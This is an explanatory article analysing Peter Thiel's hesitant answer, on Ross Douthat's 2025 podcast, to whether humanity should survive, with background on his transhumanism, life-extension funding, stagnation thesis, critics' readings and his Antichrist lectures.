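# Peter Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should survive

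## Thiel, transhumanism and the idea of a successor species before 2025

On 26 June 2025 the investor Peter Thiel appeared on the New York Times podcast "Interesting Times", where the host, columnist Ross Douthat, asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then said he wanted human bodies radically transformed. The exchange drew notice because a rich and politically connected backer of technology appeared to find the question hard. A couple of months later the host of another podcast, Straight White American Jesus, described the interview as "clipped endlessly".

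People who discuss the exchange often confuse three ideas: that humans should die out, that humans should change, and that artificial intelligence should replace them. Thiel had promoted changing humans for about twenty years, usually as a fight against ageing and death. The idea that AI should replace humans has a separate history, and Thiel's best-documented part in it before 2025 was donating to people who were trying to prevent that replacement.

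### Thiel and Douthat

Thiel co-founded PayPal, the online payments company, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He spoke in support of Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. In 2022 he spent about $15 million supporting the Senate campaign of J. D. Vance, who had worked for one of his investment firms and who became vice president in January 2025. Mollman (2023) reported in *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he’s signed up to be cryogenically preserved* that Thiel had by then broken with Trump and said he would "strongly support" a presidential bid by Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida.

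Douthat comes from a different part of the American right. Harvard Magazine described him as a devoutly Catholic social conservative in a 2020 profile tied to his book *The Decadent Society*. Thiel reviewed the book that year in *Back to the Future*, for the conservative religious magazine First Things, and listed the four ailments that Douthat calls decadence: technological and economic stagnation, falling birth rates, failing institutions, and a culture that keeps remaking its old hits. He liked the book but complained that Douthat had not pressed the theme hard enough and had closed with a half-joking call for prayer and a warp drive. Thiel thought technologists needed goals that were "difficult but possible", such as cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

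*Go West, Old Man*, a review in The New Atlantis, says that Douthat in turn acknowledges a debt to Thiel, but that the two men disagree about the causes of stagnation. On its reading, Thiel blames regulation, while Douthat thinks inventors have already made the easy discoveries and many of the hard ones. Thiel, in his own review, credits Douthat with rejecting that excuse. Whichever reviewer read the book correctly, the disagreement affects expectations for a war on ageing, because someone who thinks people stopped trying can expect much more from it than someone who thinks nature has few discoveries left.

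### The stagnation thesis

The stagnation thesis is Thiel's claim that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. Thiel (2011), in *The End of the Future*, an essay for National Review, began from a difficulty: when a single field takes half a lifetime to master, hardly anyone can weigh progress in nanotechnology against progress in string theory. (The essay opens with a passage from Revelation about famine, but as The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel founded, pointed out, its subject is innovation and not the Rapture.)

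Thiel got around the difficulty by looking at things that anyone can check. He often uses the speed of travel. Ships, trains, cars and aircraft got faster for centuries, and then airlines retired Concorde in 2003. His review of Douthat compares the Boeing 707 of 1958, which cruised at 977 kilometres an hour, with the 737 MAX, which cruises at 839. Other passages of the 2011 essay, which Ngo and Nixon reproduce in a collection of Thiel's statements, deal with food and pay. Grain yields rose by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 per cent in the years since, and American real wages had broadly stagnated since 1973. Thiel treats wages as indirect evidence because, he reasons, rapid invention ought to make people richer. He thinks the progress in computers and the lack of it in energy roughly cancelled out.

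On medicine, Thiel wrote that Congress had promised in 1970 to defeat cancer within six years, and that 41 years later victory looked further off. He doubted that politicians could persuade a more sceptical public to support a comparable war on Alzheimer's. Life expectancy for American men kept rising, from 67.1 years in 1970 to 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010, but the gain slowed from 4.7 years in the first two decades to 3.8 in the next two. He offered three possible causes without choosing between them: an obstructive drug regulator, feckless biologists, and the sheer complexity of the human body.

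Two of those three are human failings, and Thiel has mostly argued as if those two mattered most. In a Washington Post interview, which the longevity blog Fight Aging! reprinted as *Peter Thiel on Longevity Research and the Defeat of Aging* (2015), he complained that almost none of the US government's medical research money goes to genuine anti-ageing work, and that peer-review committees prefer cautious projects. In 2023 he told the podcaster Bari Weiss more bluntly, in a remark that Mollman quotes, that "we haven't even tried" and that people should either conquer death "or at least figure out why it's impossible."

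Under this thesis, death is a problem that people gave up on solving. If medicine slowed because institutions grew timid, then the failure to stop ageing so far is weak evidence about whether it can be stopped. A fairly obvious weakness in this argument is that progress would also be slow if ageing were just very hard to treat. The second half of Thiel's remark to Weiss allows for that possibility.

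Critics also dispute Thiel's premise of stagnation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that small advances combine into large shifts, and that the internet and AI are already remaking economies and governments. It attributes the trouble to misaligned institutions and incentives, which is closer to Thiel's view than the title suggests. In *Peter Thiel is utterly wrong about Alzheimer's*, a researcher who runs a long study of people at risk of the disease told Engadget that the first drugs only treated symptoms. Doctors can now act on amyloid, one of the proteins involved, the researcher said, and trials aimed at a second protein, tau, are under way. This is a good answer to the claim that there has been no progress, but a weaker one to the claim that progress has been slow.

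In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel also gave a deeper reason than regulation for the slowdown in science, arguing that people let it happen because science frightened them. He said nuclear weapons frightened them first, after a delay of about 25 years, followed by other technologies with apocalyptic potential. He thought the fear had grounds but still called the slowdown a catastrophe and put himself in the "accelerationist camp". He raises the same worry, that fear of disaster will stop progress, in his lectures on the Antichrist, his name for a world government that would gain power by promising safety.

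### Thiel's record on death

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. In the 2025 interview, Thiel recalled that in 1999 or 2000 PayPal took its staff to a "freezing party", which was like a Tupperware party for cryonics policies. Cryonics means freezing a dead person's body or head in the hope of later revival. Luke Nosek, one of his co-founders, was enthusiastic about it. The account relies on Thiel's memory about 25 years later. He told the story to make a point about decline, because he thought a few people back then still believed that science would save them.

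His own cryonics arrangement is better documented. The Telegraph reported in 2014 that he had signed up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, and he confirmed to Weiss in 2023 that he had signed up for preservation. But he called it "an ideological statement" and did not necessarily expect it to work. When Weiss asked whether he had enrolled anyone he loved, he said he was not convinced by it. Mollman notes that Alcor describes cryonics as a pause in the dying process, but also quotes Clive Coen, a neuroscientist at King's College London, who called it "a hopeless aspiration that reveals an appalling ignorance of biology." Thiel's position is odd but coherent, because he thinks the attempt is worth making even if this version of it fails.

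Thiel spent larger sums on the biology of ageing. Cha (2015), in *Tech Titans’ Latest Project*, describes a dinner he gave in 2004, soon after the sale of PayPal, to collect ideas for doing good with his fortune. The guests included Cynthia Kenyon, who had doubled the lifespan of a roundworm by disabling a single gene, and Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist who wants to treat ageing as damage that medicine can repair. Two years later Thiel pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research*, 2006). *Help Meet Peter Thiel's $3 Million Matching Grant For SENS Research*, from the campaigners at Fight Aging!, explains that $3 million of this was matching money. Thiel would add one dollar for every two that other donors gave, so the foundation had to raise $6 million to collect it all. His venture firm,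 Founders Fund, also backed Halcyon Molecular, a company that hoped to defeat ageing through genome sequencing but went bankrupt in 2012.

The best-known sentence on the subject is from *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), Thiel's essay for Cato Unbound. He opens it with a list of things he opposes, including punitive taxation, totalitarianism and "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual." By calling this an "ideology", he treats the certainty of death as a belief that people could give up. The rest of the essay is about escaping politics, which Thiel hoped to do in cyberspace, in outer space, or on "seasteads", new settlements on the ocean. Jeet Heer, in The Nation (2025), lists seasteading among Thiel's "post-human" solutions, along with cryonics, Mars and AI. That seems wrong about seasteading at least, since the people on the platforms would be ordinary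 humans with a different government.

By 2015 Thiel was stating the aim without qualification, telling the Washington Post that if it were possible to enable people to live forever, "we should do that." He rejected appeals to nature, comparing them to the nineteenth-century argument that women should go without pain relief in childbirth because the pain was natural.

Thiel is a Christian and does not see his religion as an obstacle here. He explained the connection that same year in *Against Edenism*, also for First Things. He argues that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, where the tree of life means that "the curse of death is lifted". Nobody can go back to Eden, he says, because a planet of ten billion people needs advanced technology to feed itself. Jews and Christians may hope for the mastery of chaos and chance, which personal immortality requires, since a person can live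 forever only where no accidents happen. In his view, if God works through people to build part of his kingdom now, then science is an ally of faith, and believers should side with optimistic atheists over pessimistic ones.

Philosophy for Life's *On Peter Thiel, radical life extension, and the state* quotes a shorter version of the point, which Thiel made in a conversation with the theologian N. T. Wright. Thiel was struck by "how similar" transhumanism and Christianity are, and the part of Christianity he believed most strongly was that death is evil. Many Christians would agree that death is an enemy but deny that human research can defeat it. *Against Edenism* answers them only if the reader accepts that God may use such research to do so.

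In these essays and interviews, Thiel wants individual people to go on living. He says little about redesigning them and does not discuss whether the species should continue.

### From altered humans to a successor

Life extension, taken far enough, might still produce a posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans but so altered that it may no longer count as human. The extreme case is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. Philosophers have not settled whether the upload would be the same person, still alive, or only a copy with the memories of someone who had died.

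A successor species is a new kind of being, biological or digital, that would take humanity's place, possibly without any human surviving in any form. Thiel's early gifts in AI went to people who feared something like this. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a partial transcript of a podcast from August 2024, describes him as an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on preventing a superintelligent machine from destroying its makers. MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, confirms the funding, with $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, the fifth-largest total from any named donor. It lists the foundation as a past contributor, meaning one that has given less than $500 in the last five years. Founders Fund was also an early investor in DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI, so the gifts to MIRI are better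 evidence that Thiel took superhuman AI seriously than that he had a settled view of it.

The most famous quarrel over a digital successor was between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, and did not involve Thiel. They argued at a birthday party for Musk in California's wine country, in 2015 according to a 2023 New York Times account, or in 2013 according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heard them argue, wrote in his book *Life 3.0* that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds run free. Musk asked how Page could be so sure that such minds would not destroy everything humans care about, and Page called him a "speciesist".

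Speciesism means favouring one's own species merely because it is one's own. Philosophers first used the word against people who discount the suffering of animals, and Page applied it to people who put humans before machines. The charge has some force, because running on silicon would be a poor reason to ignore a machine that was conscious and could suffer. But it does not establish Page's conclusion. Someone who gives a conscious machine the same moral weight as a person can still object to its replacing anybody, just as a person who thinks all nations equal can object when one of them wipes out another. And a person does not have to favour humans as such to ask Musk's question about what the machines would do.

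From 2022 the idea was taken up by a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up more energy, and that life and intelligence are such forms. They concluded that the growth of intelligence continues a tendency of the universe and that people should help it along. The last step does not follow, because a physical tendency is not by itself a reason to assist it. In their founding notes of 2022 they also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, which they presented as a contrast with transhumanism.

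They were right to draw the contrast. A transhumanist who wants to cure ageing has failed if the patients die, whereas on the view in those notes the project could succeed even if intelligence spread to the stars without humans. When Thiel spoke to the Hoover Institution about the "accelerationist camp", he was using the word in an older and looser sense. He was talking about deregulation and the lack of progress on cancer, and did not mention machines taking over from people.

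## What Douthat asked and what Thiel answered

Douthat raised the idea of a successor species a little over half an hour into the conversation. The show notes to The New York Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025) list a running time of one hour and a chapter titled "How will the human race evolve? Should it?" starting at 35 minutes 23 seconds. The chapter lasts six and a half minutes. The two men had already discussed stagnation, life extension, Trump, Mars and, for about seven minutes, AI.

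### Thiel's estimate of AI in June 2025

Thiel spent much of those seven minutes playing down AI. He called it "more than a nothing burger" but "less than the total transformation of our society", an answer he described as stupid and which the Baptist theologian R. Albert Mohler (2025) quotes in *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?* Thiel ranked AI with the internet of the late 1990s, big enough to create some great companies but perhaps not to end the stagnation. (Mohler's summary compares it to the personal computer instead.) Thiel doubted that a shortage of intelligence was the "gating factor", the thing that holds everything else back, though people who expect more from AI often reason that a machine much cleverer than humans would quickly solve the remaining problems in science. His doubt fits his habit of blaming timid institutions.

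Thiel still favoured building AI. "AI's better than the alternative, and the alternative is nothing at all," he said, in a remark Complex reported. He added that people talk only about AI because so little else is happening. His main complaint about AI was that it might not change enough. Douthat then turned to people who hope to build a god.

### The exchange

Douthat began by saying that a number of people deeply involved in AI see it as a route to "transcendence of our mortal flesh", by "some kind of creation of a successor species" or a merger of mind and machine. He asked whether Thiel thought this was irrelevant fantasy, hype from people who raise money by pretending to build a "machine god", delusion, or something to worry about. Thiel answered, "Um, yeah." Heer (2025) reproduces this part at length in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*.

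The meaning of Thiel's "yeah" is unclear. Douthat had just asked whether he worried, so Thiel may have meant that he did, or he may only have been filling a pause while he thought. Douthat moved on before Thiel could explain. "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" he said. This was a leading question, and it changed the subject from whether AI builders are deluded to what Thiel himself wants.

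Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat told him he was hesitating. Thiel got as far as "Well, I don't know. I would — I would —" before Douthat, laughing nervously, broke in again to say that this was a long hesitation, according to Stonestreet and Morris in *Transumanism is a Christian Heresy (and a False Gospel)*. Thiel replied, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then asked more bluntly, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said "Yes", Douthat said "OK", and Thiel continued with "But".

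The Times published an edited transcript, and print doesn't show well how long a silence lasts. Comment, a Christian magazine whose editorial opens with the exchange, says it took about twenty seconds and marks a further pause just before "Yes", which is missing from the version Heer reproduces. Between the "Uh" and the "But" the two men speak about thirty words, which takes roughly twelve seconds at an ordinary pace. If Comment's figure is about right, the remaining eight seconds or so were silence and trailing off, spread over several gaps. Eight seconds is long for a question that most people would answer at once, but no single pause can have been as long as the commentary might suggest. Douthat also called the hesitation long when it was perhaps half over, which probably makes listeners notice the rest of it more.

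The recording may also contain a "yes" that the printed version lacks. The podcast Straight White American Jesus played the clip, and its transcript has Thiel's second attempt as "Well, I— Yes, I don't know." If that is right, he had half agreed before Douthat asked the blunter question. But the same transcript attributes the line about being hesitant to Thiel, when it was plainly Douthat's, so the extra word is weak evidence.

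Other versions are less accurate. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) has Thiel replying that he wasn't "opposed to that" when Douthat asked whether he hoped the human race would survive. Those words are not in the exchange the Times printed, and they make a plain answer sound grudging. Stonestreet and Morris give the question as "Should the human race continue?" Douthat's two verbs were "endure" and "survive", and the wording matters because much of the argument depends on what Thiel thought he was agreeing to.

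### What came after the "Yes"

The sentence that began with "But" continued: "I also would like us to radically solve these problems." The words just before it don't make clear which problems he meant. In the longer quotation in Brown Political Review's *The Barbarism of Progress*, he hesitates ("I don't know, yeah") and then mentions "transhumanism", a word Douthat had used in his preamble. Thiel seems to have returned to the topic that Douthat had raised and then dropped.

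Thiel described the transhumanist ideal as a "radical transformation" in which the natural human body becomes an "immortal body". He then said that a transvestite changes clothes and a transsexual changes sex organs, a comparison that drew almost as much attention as his pause. His complaint about sex changes was that they alter too little, whereas conservatives who object to them usually call them unnatural. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the passage, in which Thiel said "We want more transformation than that" and wanted the change to reach the heart, the mind and "your whole body."

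Thiel then claimed that the Christian objection to transhumanism is the same one he had just made to surgery. Transhumanism changes only the body, he said, while Christianity requires that you also "transform your soul". Mohler, who thinks technology is a poor substitute for the gospel, called this "a pretty key insight".

Thiel had made this argument three years earlier, when he told the writer Mary Harrington that the right Christian criticism of transhumanism is "that it's not radical enough", because it works on bodies and leaves souls alone. Her UnHerd article *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022) reports the conversation. She had asked him whether people could keep their humanity when technology is so transformative, a question close to Douthat's, and her impression was that he found it largely academic. So by June 2025 Thiel had a stock answer about altering human beings,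 which he gave Douthat after saying "Yes".

### The quarrel about grace

Douthat, a Catholic, agreed that religion should be a friend to scientific progress. But he objected that Christianity promises a perfected body and soul as a gift of God's grace, and that someone who tries to get there alone "with a bunch of machines" is "likely to end up a dystopian character". He allowed that a heretical form of Christianity could teach something else.

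Thiel replied that the word "nature" does not occur in the Old Testament. As he understands it, the inspiration of Judaism and Christianity is to overcome nature, and the closest Christian equivalent to a natural state is the fallen state, which people are supposed to transcend with God's help. He had also made this point to Harrington, saying that an eternal, unchanging nature is a classical idea and not a Christian one.

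Thiel's reply only partly answers Douthat. Douthat had said that people cannot perfect themselves, not that human nature must stay as it is, which a believer in the resurrection of the body could hardly say. Thiel's phrase "with God's help" meets that objection only if God may work through laboratories, as Thiel had argued in *Against Edenism*. Douthat responded that most of the people trying to build a machine god do not think they are cooperating with the God of the Bible. Thiel has therefore defended his own hopes but done little to defend theirs.

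The point about the Old Testament is also weaker than it sounds. A book can lack a general word for nature and still describe a created order that its readers ought to respect, and in the first chapter of Genesis, God calls that order good. Paul uses the Greek word for nature several times in the New Testament. The theologians who shaped Douthat's church taught that grace perfects nature rather than abolishing it, so a Catholic doesn't have to choose between accepting nature and overcoming it.

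The two men argued about this again near the end of the hour. Douthat said that God sent Christ into a stagnant and decadent Roman Empire and would step in again at some point. Thiel replied, "I'm not that Calvinist," referring to the Protestant tradition that puts most weight on God's control of events. Douthat told him that this was just Christianity. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025) quotes with approval Thiel's remark from the same part of the interview that "attributing too much causation to God is always a problem". Thiel leaves a great deal to human effort, both in perfecting the body and in keeping civilisation going. He does not think the outcome is guaranteed, so he cannot answer a question about humanity's survival as easily as a believer who thinks God has guaranteed it.

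### Why he would not be uploaded

When Douthat pressed him about the AI builders, Thiel repeated that they were not ambitious enough, this time physically as well as spiritually. Cryonics seemed to him like a relic of 1999. Some of its old enthusiasts now talk about mind uploading instead, but "I'd rather have my body," Thiel said. "I don't want just a computer program that simulates me."

People dispute whether an upload would still be the same person, and Thiel's word "simulates" suggests he thinks it would be only a copy. He hates death, and a copy would not let him escape it. This explains why he can want to change the body more than almost anyone does and still refuse to give it up.

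### Four questions in one

Thiel said Douthat's question contained many others, but he did not list them. Douthat's preamble and Thiel's answer suggest at least four.

| Question | Thiel's position | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Should humanity avoid extinction? | Answered: yes | His one-word reply to "Should the human race survive?" |
| Should it stay biologically as it is? | Answered: no | His wish for an immortal body and for changes to heart, mind and "whole body" |
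| Would radically altered descendants count as the human race? | Implied: yes | He talks throughout of "you" changing "your" body, as though the same people carry on |
| May AI replace it? | Left open | He refused uploading for himself and did not discuss machines that replace everyone |

Thiel's "Yes" to survival means different things depending on whether altered descendants count. Suppose that in three hundred years nobody ages, and everybody has organs and a brain that no doctor of today would recognise. Someone who uses "human race" to mean a family line will say that it has survived, while someone who means the species *Homo sapiens* may say that it died out. Torres calls an extinction "terminal" if our species dies out, and "final" if it also leaves no successors. Thiel's "Yes" rules out a final extinction, but whether it rules out a terminal one depends on what he takes a human being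 to be, which Douthat did not ask him.

As Thiel describes it, the change differs from ordinary succession, in which one kind of being disappears and another takes its place. The people alive now would survive the change, so no one would be replaced. He said "we want" as if everyone agreed, and did not say what should happen to people who would rather keep their old bodies.

There is very little evidence of Thiel's view on AI replacing humanity. Torres, a severe critic, writes that Thiel does not endorse it "as far as I can tell". Thiel's refusal to be uploaded suggests the same, since it would be odd to want so badly to keep his own body and feel relaxed about the end of everybody else's. But he could decline to become software and still think it acceptable for machines to replace humans after him. Douthat's preamble about a successor species had raised this question more directly than the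 other three, and Thiel never came back to it.

### Explanations of the pause

People who have listened to Thiel for years have a mundane explanation, that he often talks like this. *Peter Thiel's Rise to Wealth and Libertarian Futurism*, a Hacker News thread started by vrikhter (2012), includes a passage from George Packer's 2011 New Yorker profile of him. When Packer asked about the two sides of an argument over seat belts, Thiel made about six false starts before saying that belts are safer but that going without one makes a driver more careful. He then fastened his own. Nobody takes his hesitation over seat belts as evidence of a hidden wish for harm.

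Thiel also stalled on other questions in the Douthat interview. One was about Trump's first term, when Thiel had hoped that Trump would at least start a conversation about stagnation, a hope he now called "a preposterous fantasy". Another was whether God is in control of history, on which Thiel already had a view. In an earlier interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, he had said, "I'm against both Calvinism and so-called rationalism." Thiel can hesitate over a question he settled long ago, so his hesitation is poor evidence that he has no opinion. But habit doesn't fully explain his hesitation over human survival. The host of Straight White American Jesus, who knows the mannerism, thought it was worse than usual there, and habit doesn't explain why Thiel remarked on implicit questions or began a sentence with "But".

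Thiel may also have been cautious, though that would explain his silence about AI as a successor better than it explains his stammer. As an investor, he may not have wanted to publicly judge what his peers are trying to build, and he does think about how his positions will look. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* quotes his calculation from 2016 that "nobody would be mad at me for supporting Trump if he lost". But a man guarding his reputation would have said "of course" to Douthat straight away, because the delay hurt him a good deal and that answer would have done him no harm.

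What Thiel said around the pause lends little support to the reading that made the clip famous, which is that he really was unsure whether humanity should go on. A transcript can't rule out that he had doubts, and Techdirt holds a version of this reading. The best evidence for it is that he said "I don't know". But when Douthat asked explicitly about survival, Thiel paused and then said "Yes", and he went on to talk about how people might stop dying. He gave no argument for extinction there, even to rebut it. Commonweal, which dislikes him, also concludes that he does not want the end of humanity as such.

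Thiel's answers fit better with a dispute over what "the human race" includes. He twice began "I would", the first words of "I would prefer", so he may have been starting to agree and looking for a way to attach a condition. The condition he eventually attached was about changing the body. Douthat's first verb, "endure", could also have made agreement harder, because it can suggest lasting unchanged, which Thiel does not want. He agreed in a word to "survive", which suggests this less strongly. The weak point in this explanation is that Thiel never said the word "human" troubled him. Douthat could have asked which questions Thiel had in mind, but instead asked whether the human race should survive.

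## How critics read the pause, and what Thiel has said since

Douthat never found out which questions Thiel had in mind, so critics offered their own explanations for the pause. Over the next year or so, they variously attributed it to contempt for ordinary people, coldness, a plan for a new species, impatience with death, or a spreading doubt about humanity. All relied on the same short exchange, though several reported only part of it.

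### Secession and detachment

Thiel had told Douthat that progress stopped around the time of Woodstock, when "the hippies won". Writing in The Nation four days after the interview, Heer answered that Nixon won, and after him Reagan and Thatcher, whose lower taxes and deregulation are much the same policies that Thiel recommends. If stagnation is still as bad as Thiel believes, those policies have failed. Heer thinks that Thiel and other plutocrats, disappointed by politics, are now toying with "secession from society and the human species".

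Heer's political argument is serious, but he has less evidence for his claim about the species. He also cites Mark Zuckerberg, who had moved his charitable money from poor people to scientific research, and Jeff Bezos, who had more or less rented Venice for his wedding. At most, these examples show rich men keeping their distance from everybody else. Commonweal recounts that Thiel also complained to Douthat that so few Millennials dream of living forever, which he would have little reason to mind if he planned to leave other people behind. Heer would have a better case about results than about motives. Treatments that stop ageing would probably reach the rich first, and Thiel did not address how anyone else would get them in his answer.

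Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, worried more about Thiel's manner. In an essay that Techdirt republished, he granted that Thiel had said nothing "overtly monstrous" and had been thoughtful about stagnation and political decay. But he was disturbed that Thiel treated the survival of the species like an abstract puzzle. He wrote that during the pause Thiel was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction", because he "loves ideas more than people". As evidence, Brock cited Thiel's calculation about backing Trump in 2016.

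Thiel's silence does not show what he was weighing. His remark about implicit questions shows that he was analysing what Douthat had asked, so Brock is half right. But the remark fits sorting out what "the human race" covers at least as well as it fits comparing extinction with the alternatives. Brock also leaves out the "Yes", the answer Thiel reached. His complaint about Thiel's manner would survive if he had included it, since a person can give the right answer and still find the question merely interesting. Whether that is a vice is less clear. An anonymous reader suggested under the essay that some people cannot stop thinking this way, and can only choose between talking honestly and impersonating someone more typical. In any case, Thiel is not detached about death, which he has called evil and spent millions of dollars fighting.

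### A new species

On 11 July 2025 Torres compared Thiel with twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted some groups within the species to dominate the rest. Torres wrote that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want an entirely new species "to take over and rule the world". This reading is compatible with Thiel's "Yes", which Torres had quoted a few lines earlier, because Thiel could say it sincerely while having in mind descendants whom nobody today would recognise as human.

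The word "species" came from Douthat, though, and Thiel talked about changing "your whole body". By the usual textbook test of whether two groups can interbreed, a person who had a rebuilt heart and did not age would still belong to *Homo sapiens* unless the changes affected the genes that people pass on. Thiel did not say whether they would. He also said nothing about ruling the world. Eugenicists decided who else should have children, often by force, whereas Thiel described people altering themselves. The comparison with eugenics is fairer in that both projects start from the judgment that ordinary human bodies are not good enough.

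Torres separates Thiel from people who would give up biology altogether, a position Torres calls "digital eugenics". Its supporters could turn themselves into software or build autonomous AI to replace humanity. Torres grants that Thiel wants to keep his body and does not appear to endorse replacement by AI.

Torres even argues Thiel's side on uploading. Anyone can copy a program, so one person might have two uploads, one in France and one in China. If both were that person, he would be in two places at once, and if somebody deleted one, he would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that a self cannot be duplicated and therefore cannot be uploaded. That conclusion does not follow, because the example shows only that two copies cannot both be the original, and a believer in uploading could allow just one copy.

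### Zeal for progress and a wider doubt

Alexander Stern, in the September 2025 issue of Commonweal, blamed the silence on "a peculiar and particularly zealous faith in progress" and explicitly not on "genocidal psychopathy". In his reading, Thiel sees death as the most important problem for progress to solve, and wants to get past the limits of the human form, not to end humanity. This is close to what Thiel said. Stern wrote that Thiel "eventually clarified" the point, though the answer came within about twenty seconds.

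Stern goes further at the end of the article. The physicist Ursula Franklin complained that modern societies see people as sources of problems and technology as a source of solutions, and Stern calls AI, as investors like Thiel see it, the height of that attitude. The description half fits Thiel, though Stern credits him with more faith in AI than he had shown. Thiel does blame people for most of what has gone wrong, chiefly timid regulators and cautious committees. But he looks to bolder people for the remedy, and he had just told Douthat that a shortage of intelligence was probably not what held progress back.

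By 2026 the clip had come to represent more than Thiel's own views. Comment's editorial, which opens with the exchange, treats it as "a cultural tell" from the people who build the tools everybody else uses. It argues that if they can affirm a human future only with a caveat, they may have begun to doubt much more. The editorial draws on Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, about the growing respectability of the idea that people should welcome their own extinction, and uses the term "the anti-human" for a milder attitude, the belief that human limits, including mortality, are a defect to correct.

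Thiel certainly thinks mortality is a defect. Much of medicine also treats it as one, disease by disease, and the editorial gives no rule for telling a cure from a revolt. Its point about the caveat is even weaker. Comment prints Thiel's "Yes" and cuts him off at "But", so its readers cannot see the caveat. His sentence began "But I also", which adds a second wish without withdrawing the first. One man's hesitation is also very little evidence about the people who build the tools.

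Other accounts left out more. In September 2025, The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* said that Thiel had "struggled to answer" but omitted that he did answer.

| Account | Thiel's "Yes" | What he said next |
|---|---|---|
| Heer, June 2025 | Quotes it | Quotes one sentence and summarises the rest |
| Techdirt | Omits it | Omits it |
| Torres, July 2025 | Quotes it | Summarises it and quotes part |
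| The New Republic, September 2025 | Omits it | Omits it |
| Commonweal, September 2025 | Paraphrases it | Summarises it |
| Comment, 2026 | Quotes it | Stops at "But" |

Someone who knew the interview only from Techdirt or The New Republic could reasonably believe that Thiel never said yes.

### The case for Thiel

The defence of Thiel is that Douthat's question had several meanings, that Thiel pointed this out, and that he said yes when Douthat put it more plainly. Thiel also thinks death is an evil and wants to cure it, which is close to the opposite of wanting extinction, because everybody dies in most of the ways humanity might end.

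The most useful support for this defence comes from people who dislike Thiel. Stern rules out a wish for extinction, and Torres tentatively rules out a wish for replacement by AI. Joe Lonsdale, a friend who co-founded Palantir with him, has defended Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist but does not discuss the pause. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale argues that Thiel saw the importance of Facebook and Trump before others did, and so has earned an open mind when he turns to a strange subject. A reader replied that an early stake in Facebook is an odd credential for predictions about the end of the world. Lonsdale's better argument is that an old story can serve as a rough first model of a new danger, even for someone who does not take the story literally.

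The defence establishes that Thiel wants humanity to survive. A person can want that and still be willing to take large risks with humanity's survival, and the Antichrist lectures are better evidence of his attitude to such risks than the pause is.

### The Antichrist argument

Thiel had been giving these talks for some time before he met Douthat. The New Republic quotes a 2023 talk at Oxford in which he rejected the usual view that nothing is worse than Armageddon. "Perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon," he said.

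Thiel's reasoning starts from dangers that most people accept are real. Nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI might each cause a catastrophe, and he told Douthat, in a remark that Lonsdale quotes, that people's default answer is "one-world governance". So a leader could take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and promising peace and safety. Keeping that promise would mean stopping dangerous inventions, and with no rival states left, the leader could stop them everywhere. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views written for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom work on AI risk), adds the premise that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. If that is so, people ought to accept some danger from AI, because halting it in the name of safety would leave no promising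 way to avoid stagnation.

This would give Thiel a reason to hesitate that his critics did not consider. Someone who suspects that a world tyranny would be worse than Armageddon cannot say that humanity should survive on any terms. This explanation of the pause is only a guess, because his sentence that began with "But" led to the immortal body, not world government. The suspicion is better evidence of his priorities. He wants humanity to survive, but he may not put survival first.

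Thiel's comparison of a world state with Armageddon holds only if the state would be permanent or nearly so, because an extinct species cannot recover, whereas every empire so far has fallen. Modern surveillance might make a world state permanent, and The New Republic observes that Palantir is helping the American government extend its surveillance. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) suggests Thiel himself for the role, citing his wealth, his influence and his technology for watching citizens. The criticism is fair, but it does not refute his argument. If such tools would be terrible in the hands of a world government, Thiel is right to fear one, but he also needs to justify Palantir's work.

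Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a *katechon*, a restrainer that holds back the man of sin for a time. In Lonsdale's reading, one of the most unsettling points in Thiel's lectures is that a restrainer can become the Antichrist, and that the United States could do so if it grew into a single world order. On that view, a country could defeat the advocates of global regulation and still face the danger.

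### From San Francisco to Nashville

Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025, and leaked recordings made them national news the following month. He then set out the argument in two co-written essays for First Things. The second, written with Sam Wolfe, appeared in summer 2026. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the second essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who cites climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. Thiel calls people who unwittingly help such a figure "legionnaires". He includes the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

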